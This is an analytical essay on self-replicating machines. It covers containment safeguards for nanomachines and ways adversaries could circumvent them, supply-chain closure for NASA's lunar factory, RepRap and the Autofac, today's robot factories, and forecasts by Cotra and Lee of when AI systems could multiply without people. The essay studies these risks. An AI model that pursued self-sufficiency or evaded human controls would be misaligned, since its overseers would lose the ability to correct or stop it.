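Phoenix and Drexler listed three abilities that such systems don't need: moving about, using natural resources and mutating incrementally. A fabricator fixed to a frame can't move away, and it loses its power and instructions if someone removes it. Machinery that accepts only a simple purified chemical, such as acetylene, can't use a leaf as raw material. Without heritable changes, later generations can't gradually acquire either ability.

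The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Mike Treder ran, made a similar argument by listing what grey goo would require. Freitas and Merkle quote the list: mobility, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with computers to read them, a metabolism that breaks random matter down into usable chemicals, and the ability to fabricate parts. All five would have to fit into one tiny package. A nanofactory's fabricators can only fabricate parts, so it is very hard to see how a nanofactory could turn into grey goo by accident.

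Phoenix and Drexler reserved the term "self-replicating" for a single machine that carries both the tools and the instructions to copy itself, so they didn't apply it to their factory. The factory is still a replicator in the wider sense of the word.

### Instructions from outside

In the broadcast architecture, as Freitas and Merkle explain, one large computer holds the plans and sends out one simple step at a time, such as moving an arm or closing a grip, which a vast number of constructors carry out together. Each constructor can be much smaller because it needs no memory for plans and almost no machinery to interpret them, and an operator can switch all of them to a new product at once. The idea goes back to the NASA study of 1980, whose members noted that people on Earth could direct a lunar factory's work from a distance. Drexler later proposed it for nanomachines, with pressure waves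 carrying the instructions.

Freitas and Merkle call this arrangement inherently safe because a constructor can't function on its own. That reasoning is convincing for a constructor that washes down a drain, but less so for a mistake in the central computer, because every constructor would carry it out at once. The operator could at least switch the computer off.

The design gives no protection against whoever controls the transmitter or anyone who can imitate its signal. Cells have the same weakness. A cell's nucleus sends out messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes build whatever the messages specify, so a virus can reproduce by supplying its own messages. In comments that Freitas and Merkle quote, Freeman Dyson said that encryption to prevent hijacking was the most interesting idea in the proposed rules, and wondered whether cells had evolved something like it. Encryption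 would keep strangers from commanding the constructors, but a competent builder could still give a new machine its own computer and plans.

### Missing ingredients

A vitamin part limits a replicator because the replicator needs it to reproduce but can't make it. The safest vitamin is one that doesn't occur in nature. The gut bacterium that needs thymidine can keep reproducing inside the gut, because thymidine is already there. If the engineers had made it depend on a synthetic chemical instead, it would have stopped reproducing everywhere once people stopped supplying the chemical. Freitas and Merkle describe this kind of dependence as a common safeguard for artificial cells.

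A machine that escapes by accident can't make the vitamin it depends on unless its abilities change, so vitamin dependence works best alongside a rule against evolution. Someone who wants the machine to spread could make and distribute the vitamin, or design a version that doesn't need it. Those tasks might be difficult, and a vitamin that only a few factories can make would at least delay an attacker. The protection would then come from controlling those factories rather than from the machine's design.

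### Descriptions that can't change a little

Von Neumann's machines can evolve because a small change in the description can produce a slightly different machine that still works. The Foresight Institute's guidelines would prevent such evolution by encrypting the description. The replicator copies the encrypted text and decodes it only when it builds a new machine. The designer chooses a code in which a single copying error scrambles the whole decoded description, so that line of replicators dies out.

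This rule deliberately separates the copying threshold from the improvement threshold. The machine can copy itself, but its descendants can't become better at finding food, avoiding detection or doing without a vitamin, so the other safeguards keep working over many generations.

Encryption does not slow the copying, however. The machines in Freitas's calculation never change, and they still multiply from one to 50 million tonnes in under two hours. A replicator that was dangerous from the start would remain just as dangerous, and fewer of its copies would be defective. Whoever holds the key can also write an improved description, encrypt it correctly and release it.

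### The Foresight guidelines

In February 1999, Drexler and 11 others met at a workshop in Monterey, California, that led to a set of guidelines. These require that artificial replicators be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They recommend making replicators depend on artificial vitamins or a single artificial fuel, broadcasting their instructions, encrypting their descriptions, and keeping audit trails of what they have made. They also suggest routing control signals through the whole device so that a broken-off piece can't work alone.

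Another recommendation is to program a termination date into each device. How much this helps depends on the copying time. A machine that copies itself once a month and stops after a year can have at most 12 generations, or about 4,000 descendants. A machine that copies itself every 100 seconds could go through 864 generations in a day, and Freitas's replicators would need only about 110 doublings to consume the biosphere. For fast machines, a generation counter like the one the NASA team proposed would be much safer than a date.

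Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing turned the guidelines into scorecards in 2004, with suggestions from Drexler. Developers, companies and governments were to rate their own compliance with each rule from 0 to 5. This version went further than the first by asking manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances.

Compliance with the guidelines was voluntary, on the model of the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed although they didn't have to. That is a good precedent for researchers who want to be careful, but weak evidence about people who don't. In June 2000, Zyvex, where both Freitas and Merkle worked, became the first company to support the guidelines. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that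 called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### Who could get round the rules?

Phoenix and Treder tried to design a nanofactory that would be safe even with an untrustworthy user. It would request authorization from a central controller before making anything, build only designs with a valid cryptographic signature, and disable itself permanently if anyone disconnected it. Customers could still invent products, but only by arranging ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each. The blocks would contain no machinery for molecular construction, so customers could not combine them into a new nanofactory.

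This is better than the other safeguards at stopping a thief or a malicious customer. Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", and pointed to smart cards, digital phones and digital rights management. Those examples are not very reassuring, because programmers had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999. A breach of a factory's controls would also be much worse. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who got one factory to build unapproved products could use it to make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies, even if every other factory remained secure.

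Neither the permission system nor the other design rules restrain someone who builds a nanofactory independently. Part of Phoenix and Treder's answer was to make safe factories so widely available that few people would have a reason to develop their own. That might satisfy people who want cheap goods, but an army that wants forbidden weapons would still have a reason to build its own factory.

In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that most guidelines and built-in controls "can be circumvented by a sophisticated and determined adversary". He thought defence might require an active system to detect and disable hostile machines, but admitted that attackers could turn such a system against itself, as in autoimmune disease.

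Phoenix and Drexler also considered deliberate misuse the more serious danger. They wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, but they thought builders would have little incentive to make one. Weapons that don't replicate would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment, so they saw military competition and arms control as the main problem. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) took the same position, but added that nobody could rule out someone deliberately combining everything grey goo requires. The Center worried about blackmailers and reckless hobbyists, among others, because people already write and release computer viruses for no profit.

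The group behind the guidelines didn't endorse a treaty. They argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Freitas and Merkle add that a ban on all research would mostly stop the people who would have developed defences, so they prefer to prohibit only the dangerous kinds of replicator. But people could evade a narrow ban too. The argument about the 0.01 percent therefore supports having monitoring and defences whatever the law says, and it assumes that those defences can work.

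### What the arguments assume

The case for containing nanomachines rests on the following premises, which may hold for one kind of machine and fail for another:

- **Detection.** Rapid copying produces heat, dust or some other sign that people can distinguish from ordinary activity.
- **Time.** People can respond before the population grows too large for their defences.
- **Supply.** The machines need something that they can't find, make, replace or stockpile, and people control it.
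- **Instructions.** The machines can't store or write their own plans, and nobody hostile controls the source.
- **Immobility.** The machines stay where people put them, and their parts can't work separately.
- **No improvement.** Neither the machines nor their descendants can acquire abilities that defeat the other safeguards.
- **Willingness.** The builders want the machines contained, and the people able to stop them are prepared to do so.

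## How much of its own supply chain must a self-reproducing industry contain?

The description of a factory is much easier to copy than the factory itself. Freitas and Gilbreath report the NASA team's estimate that its self-replicating lunar factory would take about 272 billion bits to describe, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. More than a third of that is a map of the landing site. The factory is harder to copy because making an electric motor from Moon rock takes mines, furnaces, a wire mill and machine tools, most of which contain motors themselves.

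Von Neumann could concentrate on the description because his machine found its parts floating around it. For a factory that starts from ore, closure is the harder requirement. An instruction to fit a bearing is useless unless some machine in the factory can make bearings, and that machine has parts of its own that the factory must also make.

Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* states the rule strictly: the factory must make every one of its parts and every tool needed to make them. Freitas and Merkle credit Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit with nearly complete closure of parts a century ago, because it took in iron ore, limestone and coal and turned out finished cars. But that closure covered only the making of cars, and to copy itself, the complex would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and lathes.

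Does the list of parts ever end? Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r further kinds that aren't yet on the list. Those require more kinds in turn, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the list ends at 2,000 kinds. If r is 0.9, it ends at 10,000, and if r is 1 or more, it never ends. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the NASA design, used this as the theoretical test of whether closure is possible. In practice r should fall as the list grows, because new machines use many of the same screws, wires and motors as the old ones. The world economy makes all its own machines, so the list must end somewhere, but we can't tell from this how short it could be.

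A factory that can make every kind of part may still take too long to copy itself, so Freitas and Zachary also ask whether it can make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. If a copy needs 10,000 bearings and the factory makes 20 a day, the bearings alone take 500 days.

### Closure by mass, by kinds of part and by value

A single percentage for closure can mean very different things. Consider an invented 100-tonne factory that casts and machines its own frames, shafts and pipes, but buys its chips, sensors and precision bearings:

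| Measure | Made by the factory | Imported | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 99 tonnes | 1 tonne | 99% |
| Kinds of part | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |
| Value | $4 million | $6 million | 40% |

A chip plant that made its own instruments but bought its concrete and steel would have low closure by mass but high closure by value.

Space engineers usually count mass, because mass determines the cost of a rocket launch. Counting the kinds of part shows roughly how many production problems remain, though the count depends on what is considered a part. Freitas and Merkle put a modern jet aircraft at more than 200,000 unique parts, while a machine that builds itself from individual atoms could be said to use at most 92. Value is probably the best guide of the three to how much labour and equipment went into the imports. None of these measures shows whether a copy could work without the missing parts.

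### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team wanted to land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon and let it grow. It would unfold into a disc 120 metres across, with eight subsystems:

| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio beacons that let mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil with focused sunlight to make a basalt floor | 12 |
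| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, and put back the waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into minerals and then elements | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Casts parts and finishes them with lasers | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, and builds and repairs machines | 6–7 |
| Computers | Control everything | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | A roof of solar cells that supplies the power | 22 |

The seed's total mass ranges from 63 to 146 tonnes, with a nominal power supply of 1.7 megawatts. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much. A much smaller seed would also have been hard to design, because the smallest practical plant for extracting elements with acid weighs about a tonne and the factory needs two.

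The team assumed a copying time of one year and estimated the equipment needed to achieve it. Before copying itself, the seed would spend a year unpacking and laying its floor. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each of these working years, presumably because the solar cells are in darkness half the time. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the numbers as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle.

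The most careful part of the study asks whether the Moon has the right elements. For each element, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to build one kilogram of itself:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

The mass of soil needed to supply an element, per kilogram of factory, is O/(I × E), where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil's mass, and E is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the team took to be 93 percent. The soil of the lunar plains is 13.2 percent iron, so a factory that is half iron needs only about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The same soil has 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a factory that is 1 percent copper needs about 750 kilograms.

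The same load of soil can supply every element in turn, so the highest R determines how much soil must be dug. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. All the mixes the team tested reached 90 percent closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms, so the last tenth of the material could require up to a thousand times as much digging. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 or 10 percent from Earth.

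But having the right elements doesn't guarantee that a factory can make the right parts. Lunar soil contains plenty of silicon, yet a factory could have tonnes of it and still be unable to make a chip. The team didn't compile the full inventory that its own test for closure of parts requires. Instead, it argued that finitely many machines can make all the parts because there are finitely many kinds of part. That is true, but the number of machines could still be far too large for a 100-tonne seed.

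The study's figure of 90 to 96 percent closure comes from earlier work on space manufacturing that didn't involve replication. In that work, the vitamin parts sent from Earth might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team did not derive a comparable figure for its own factory. Its mass estimates list three tonnes of equipment for making electronics in brackets and exclude them from the 63-tonne total.

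Information closure was optional. The team imagined a fully autonomous factory, but also allowed for remote control from Earth, or for people to live in the factory and help it reproduce.

### What happens when imports stop?

Suppose the 100-tonne seed reaches 95 percent closure by mass. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes from Earth. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 new copies need 5,115 tonnes of imports, compared with 102,300 tonnes if they were all launched complete. But the imports double along with the factories, from 5 tonnes for the first doubling to 2,560 for the tenth.

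If Earth can send only 50 tonnes a year, the population can't grow by more than ten factories a year, whether there are 20 factories or 2,000. A fixed limit on imports therefore makes growth linear rather than exponential.

If shipments stop and there is no stockpile, the factories can't finish any more copies. They could still make the other 95 tonnes of each one, but the machinery would have no controllers. They could also keep making ordinary products until their own imported parts wore out. If those parts last ten years on average, 1,024 factories need 512 tonnes of replacements a year to maintain their numbers. Without replacements, keeping some factories running would mean stripping others for parts, and their number would fall.

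A stockpile delays this, but each doubling uses slightly more imports than all the earlier doublings combined. The 1,024 factories would need 5,120 tonnes of stockpiled imports to double once more.

Stockpiling becomes much easier as closure rises. Suppose engineers reduce the imports to 5 kilograms of chips per factory, which is 99.995 percent closure by mass. The factories still cannot reproduce without chips, but now a single truck could carry enough for all 1,024 to double. Ten more doublings would take about 5,200 tonnes of chips. If the industry had stockpiled chips, an embargo might therefore have no effect on it for years.

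The industry could also redesign its machines to use fewer imports. Halving the imported mass per factory would let the same shipments supply twice as many factories. A real lunar industry might well start with low closure and raise it in stages, so a closure figure measured at the start would soon be out of date.

### RepRap

The RepRap 3D printer, which dates from 2007, is the best-known attempt to build a partly closed replicator that the public can reproduce. In the early Darwin and Mendel models, printed plastic pieces made up 48 percent of the components. The project has also given a figure of 70 percent, which shows how much these percentages depend on what people count. It planned to print electric circuits next, which it had already done experimentally, and then try transistors, but it still expected to buy its chips.

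Owners also had to assemble each printer by hand. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* uses the term "assisted self-replicating machine", even for a hypothetical version that made 94 percent of its own parts. The designers saw this as a partnership in which people assemble and maintain the printers and get useful objects in return.

The partnership worked, judging by the number of machines. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 after two and a half years. If they all descended from one printer, that would be about 12 doublings, or one every 11 weeks. But the total doesn't show how many printers came from other printers.

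Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reported that only a tiny fraction of 3D printer owners ever printed another printer. A mass-produced printer cost much less than printing some of the parts and buying the rest. A printer takes hours to make a set of brackets, whereas an injection-moulding machine can make a bracket in seconds.

So RepRap printers spread mainly because of ordinary factories, and making printers more self-sufficient would have been a poor way to make more of them. This also means that an industry that relies heavily on suppliers might be able to do without them. It may buy parts only because that is cheaper than making them, and it would have a reason to make them if someone cut off the supply.

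### A machine shop in a shed

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposed a machine more capable than a printer, which he called the "Autofac". It is a metal shed one metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a milling machine, a lathe, a heat-treating oven, and equipment for grinding ball bearings, winding motors and drawing wire. Most of its software would run in a distant data centre. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it would build a second Autofac in about a month.

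To estimate the copying time, Feynman started from a full-sized machine shop. He took the cost of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated all the rest as labour. This came to about a year for one machinist to build another shop, and a professional machinist he consulted agreed. He then made three adjustments:

- machines at one-fifth scale work five times as fast;
- a robot that never rests puts in four times as many hours;
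- a clumsy robot takes twice as long over each task.

The result is 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or about five weeks. The year in this calculation is the time a human would take to copy a large shop, not the time an Autofac would take to copy itself. The factor of two for clumsiness is a guess, and if the robot took ten times as long as a machinist, the copying time would be six months.

Feynman expected the inputs to be, by weight, 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and all the electronics. He based these proportions on the US economy. The Autofacs would eventually build their own windmills and steel mill, and then need only a one-kilogram "starter pack" of other materials. The pack covers the 2 percent but not the lubricant, which would add more than three kilograms per copy. He hoped to make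 lubricant later from carbon dioxide.

He imagined putting the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. If the number doubled every five weeks, there would be a thousand after one year and a billion after three. A billion one-kilogram starter packs weigh a million tonnes, and suppliers would have to deliver half of them in the last five weeks. The Autofacs would also draw three terawatts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations. Although the machine has high closure by mass, supplying its small imports at this scale would require an enormous industry.

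Some readers thought he had underestimated the starter pack, because wire and electronics take far more effort to make than their weight suggests. He agreed that they are much more valuable per kilogram than steel. Others doubted that the design should avoid specialised parts. Manufacturers use plastic cases and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper or better than steel ones, so a simplified economy would do the same work less efficiently. Feynman wanted to use hardened steel cutters instead of carbide, but a reader pointed out that high-speed steel also needs uncommon metals, which replaces one import with another.

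He answered that copying time matters more than efficiency. The full-sized robot shop would weigh 6,250 kilograms and take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years there would be 16 shops weighing 100 tonnes in total, compared with a million Autofacs weighing 50,000 tonnes. His answer is good if Autofacs can reproduce in five weeks and suppliers can keep up, but if starter packs are scarce, the Autofacs would run out of them sooner than the shops would.

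Another reader asked whether each generation would be less precise than the last, as with the simulated robot arms whose small errors accumulated. Feynman replied that between about 1750 and 1840 machinists worked out how to make precise tools from less precise ones, and that an Autofac could use the same methods. He was less confident about closure of information. The machines would ask people for help with unfamiliar problems, and the number of requests per machine would have to fall faster than the number of machines rose, which he called only a hope.

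### Why are chips the hardest part to make?

The engineer George Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, said chips are at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. A lathe weighs perhaps a few hundred times as much as a part it makes, and it can make many of its own parts. A chip-making machine needs chips to run, but it can't make any of its own lenses, pumps or frames.

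To make a chip, a plant purifies silicon, grows it into a crystal and slices it into wafers. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it (lithography), etches the pattern, adds other materials, and repeats these steps many times. Each step needs its own equipment and very pure chemicals, and a speck of dust can ruin the result. As of 2025, the Dutch company ASML was the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced processors. A self-reproducing industry that made such processors would have to reproduce ASML's suppliers as well.

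Older chips would reduce the difficulty. A motor controller doesn't need the latest processor, and chips from the 1980s have much larger features, so a plant can make them with simpler equipment. But one of Feynman's readers estimated that even those chips require a couple of dozen exotic, very pure materials. The Autofacs would have to build a complex chemical industry before making their first chip.

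Engineers can also design machines that use fewer chips. Feynman preferred using one camera instead of dozens of separate sensors, and having the robot's arm pull down a hand press instead of giving the press its own motor. Solar cells are made of semiconductors too, but they don't need fine patterns, so a factory might make its own cells long before it could make a processor.

None of this much reduces the need for advanced chips in the computers that run the AI. The Autofac is simple partly because its AI runs on such chips in a data centre elsewhere. If the data centre counts as part of the system, as it must for closure of information, the system needs the chips that are hardest to make. Running a large AI model on 1980s chips would take an impractical number of them and a vast amount of power. An AI-managed industry could therefore depend more on advanced chips than NASA's factory did,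 although its robots might be simpler.

More efficient AI would reduce this need, as would a smaller model just good enough to run a factory. An industry could also stockpile chips, as in the example of the 5-kilogram import.

### A workshop or a whole economy?

Feynman began by saying that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy, and his shed can be small only because the economy supplies it.

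The strongest evidence that a closed system must be large is that some equipment doesn't work well at small sizes. A small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so Feynman guessed that a mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time. By his figures, one such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. The unit that reproduces would then be the mill and 15,000 Autofacs, even though each Autofac is only a cubic metre. Chip plants raise the size much further. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip plant and its suppliers weigh a million tonnes and can serve 100,000 factories of 100 tonnes each. They would add only 10 percent to the factories' combined mass, but the smallest closed system would weigh 11 million tonnes.

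There is also no example of a smaller closed industry. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly make more factories. That may be true of mechanical parts, but a reader of Feynman's post objected that American industry gets much of its electronics from Taiwan and China. If so, the United States isn't closed, and a workshop is much further from being closed.

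However, the existing economy makes many things that a self-reproducing industry wouldn't need. As another reader noted, the economy could still reproduce without pianos, and the same goes for most consumer goods. In the NASA figures, simplifying the design from 84 elements to 18 reduced the soil required by a factor of 66. Nobody has tried very hard to design the simplest possible economy, because people who can trade have had little reason to.

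Closure doesn't always require a large system, as bacteria show, and Drexler's molecular machines could also achieve it at a small size if they worked. Freitas and Merkle calculate that his proposed manipulator arm would weigh only about 50 times as much as one of its parts, while a chip-making machine weighs roughly 35,000 times as much as its product. But this calculation is evidence about molecular machinery, and doesn't show that a steel mill or a lithography machine could be smaller.

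Chirikjian describes a trade-off that makes the minimum hard to find. A more complex system can use simpler inputs, but it also has more to reproduce. Adding a machine may therefore bring a factory closer to closure or further away. Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, thought there was no good theory of how complex a production network must be before it closes, and that closure reduces speed. Freitas and Zachary had also written that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

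With present technology, the smallest self-reproducing industry would almost certainly be much larger than a workshop, mainly because it would have to make its own chips, and probably much smaller than the world economy. Without human workers, it would not need farms, clothing or houses, but it would still need data centres, power stations, mines, chemical works and chip plants, each big enough to work efficiently. That suggests a network of large industrial sites rather than a 100-tonne seed, though the size is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

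## How close are today's robot factories to reproducing without people?

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou where, it says, robots build robots. Four days earlier the carmaker XPENG had started an automated production line for its humanoid robot, IRON. Agile Robots has robots assembling robots in Munich, and Tesla plans to make its Optimus humanoid in very large numbers. The first three companies have automated part of a robot's assembly, but none of the four is close to having the network of mines, chip plants and power stations that a self-reproducing industry would need.

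### Who does what in the factories

At Liuzhou, UBTech's humanoids mostly carry things. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 load and transport materials and stack and unstack pallets, working with human operators. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) lists other equipment for final assembly, including robot arms designed to work beside people, power-assisted manipulators, driverless vehicles and rotating worktables. A power-assisted manipulator usually takes the weight of a part while a person guides it, so people probably still do much of the fitting. Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests.

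The plant mainly makes humanoids, not the arms, vehicles and worktables it uses to assemble them, so it could not build a second plant even if it had unlimited parts and needed no human workers.

Other companies make many of the parts in humanoids. Xpert.Digital describes a line that Eyou Robot Technology opened in Shanghai in January 2026, with a capacity of 100,000 robot joints a year. IRON can move in 76 independent ways, 34 of them outside its hands. If every robot needed 34 of these joints, Eyou's line could supply about 2,900 robots a year, and a factory making 10,000 a year would need more than three lines like it. The joints in turn need motors, gears, bearings and electronics.

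XPENG has probably automated assembly the furthest. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that, by the company's figure, machines do more than 80 percent of the line's core processes. At the launch, an IRON humanoid robot came through automated final assembly and walked off the line. But IRON robots are not building more IRONs, and XPENG wants its first ones to greet customers and guide visitors, with some inspection and light carrying at its own sites.

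XPENG also relies on many people. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that nearly 10,000 staff from the car division are supporting the robot's development. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) describes the robot's technology as fully self-developed, but XPENG doesn't manufacture all of it. Outside chip plants make the three XPENG-designed Turing AI chips in each IRON.

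The division of labour between robots and people is clearest at Agile Robots. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines in Munich where robots assemble other robots, while people build the hands and do the final assembly. The company uses Chinese suppliers. Because it also sells factory automation, it may be able to make more of its own tools than UBTech can.

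Much less is known about how Tesla will divide the work. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, published in October 2026, Optimus production is ramping up to 20,000 robots a week. We can't tell from a production rate how much of the assembly is done by robots or who makes the parts.

### Capacity is not output

Tesla's figure of 20,000 robots a week, or more than a million a year, is almost certainly a target. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that China shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total. That leaves about 1,200 for all makers outside China combined, including Tesla. *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (Richman, 2026) gives 2027 as Elon Musk's target for Optimus.

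| Company | Capacity or target | Sold or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| UBTech | 10,000 humanoids a year at Liuzhou | 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 |
| XPENG | One humanoid every 2.5 minutes at full capacity | None yet, with sales planned for 2027 |
| Agile Robots | Thousands of units in 2026 | Over 20,000 automation systems of all kinds to date |
| Tesla | 20,000 humanoids a week | At most about 1,200 in the first half of 2026 |

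The 2.5-minute figure, from *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026), is what engineers designed the line to achieve. In September, XPENG planned to start mass production by the end of 2026, but in November it postponed the start to January 2027.

Capacity figures also depend on how many hours a plant is assumed to run. The Liuzhou plant can finish a robot every ten minutes, so 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line, with 10,000-unit annual capacity, starts production* describes a line in Foshan with the same rated capacity that takes 30 minutes per robot, so it would need 5,000 hours.

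At full speed, UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou could make the 921 robots the company sold in the first half of the year in 19 shifts, so demand would have to grow a lot to fill the plant's capacity. Sales are growing very fast, though. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* reports sales of 1,079 robots for the whole of 2025, and the growth rate it gives implies only three in 2024.

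UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in that half-year. According to 中华网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026), a full-size robot must be at least 160 centimetres tall, have a fairly powerful processor, and be neither a toy nor remote-controlled. About 94 percent of the humanoids UBTech sold were not full-size, the category it makes for factories. The 40,000 that China shipped may include a similar share of small machines, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as potential factory workers.

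### How much of reproduction is assembly?

No humanoid in these factories does as much as Robot 1 was supposed to do in NASA's storeroom demonstration. A Cruzr at Liuzhou carries materials for the people and machines that assemble the next Cruzr.

If robots took over all the remaining jobs at Liuzhou, the plant would roughly match the storeroom demonstration on a much larger scale. Its closure would still be very low. UBTech describes subassembly, final assembly, testing and storage at the plant, all of which start from parts. The plant would need refined metals, chips and electricity from outside, and engineers to design the next model.

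Suppose, as an invented example, that building a humanoid takes 100 hours of human work, including mining, smelting, chip-making and design, and that assembly accounts for ten of those hours. Automating 80 percent of the assembly would save eight hours and leave 92. XPENG's 80 percent is impressive for a production line, but it doesn't measure how close the whole supply chain is to running without people.

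In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a test that avoids such percentages. She asks how much output a sector of the economy would lose if everyone in it stopped working. In every major sector, she writes, the loss has always been 100 percent. Tractors have made farms far more productive, but they still need people to run them. She uses "adequacy" to mean the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people. By this standard, a production line that still needs a person for one essential step fails just as a workshop full of hand tools does, because both stop when the people leave.

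Her scheme has two later milestones, parity and supremacy. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, as it now would in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse. Adequacy in what she calls AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip-making equipment, would roughly amount to self-sufficient AI.

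### Cotra's forecast and Lee's

Cotra's January 2026 definition counts AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep multiplying without any people. At first they might only need to make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. They would also have to repair these facilities and their equipment, and find substitutes for materials that ran short.

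The test depends on what people have installed as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI system that could run power stations through robots would still fail the test if the robots hadn't been built and people still ran the stations. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip-makers would race to automate their own work.

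She thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In the Asterisk debate, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

In an older forecast, from 2024, the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa estimated that AI would need even longer, more than a century, to become independent without human help. The lack of human help makes a big difference, because Cotra and Lee both assume that companies will build most of the robots and automate most of the factories for their own reasons, so the AI wouldn't have to start from nothing. Yamakawa's forecast for an AI working alone is therefore compatible with Cotra's forecast for an industry that people are automating as fast as they can.

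### What they disagree about

Lee doubts that robots will soon have good enough hands. He said that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, although it looks difficult, whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Cotra suspects that poor "brains" hold humanoids back more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could combine other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what cameras miss.

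Evidence from the factories partly supports Lee. Agile Robots leaves the hands to people, and XPENG's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November that IRON's hands were still at an early stage, even though each can move in 21 independent ways. But a hand may be clumsy because of bad software rather than bad fingers, so this evidence doesn't show which of them is right about the cause. Lee also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

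His argument about repair seems stronger to start with. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless to most businesses. The number of robots in service can't stay above

robots made per year × average working life in years

A plant making 10,000 robots a year could keep only about 190 in service if each lasted a week and nobody could repair them. If they lasted ten years, it could keep 100,000.

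Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate a trend if robots as good as human bodies existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but thought that reliability doesn't improve as predictably. Ten years earlier, he said, Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long the last fraction would take. He also said that Starship's delivery robots had seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still hadn't, although they needed no major breakthrough. To assess the reliability of humanoids, we would need records of how often they break and how much repairs cost, because sales figures don't show either.

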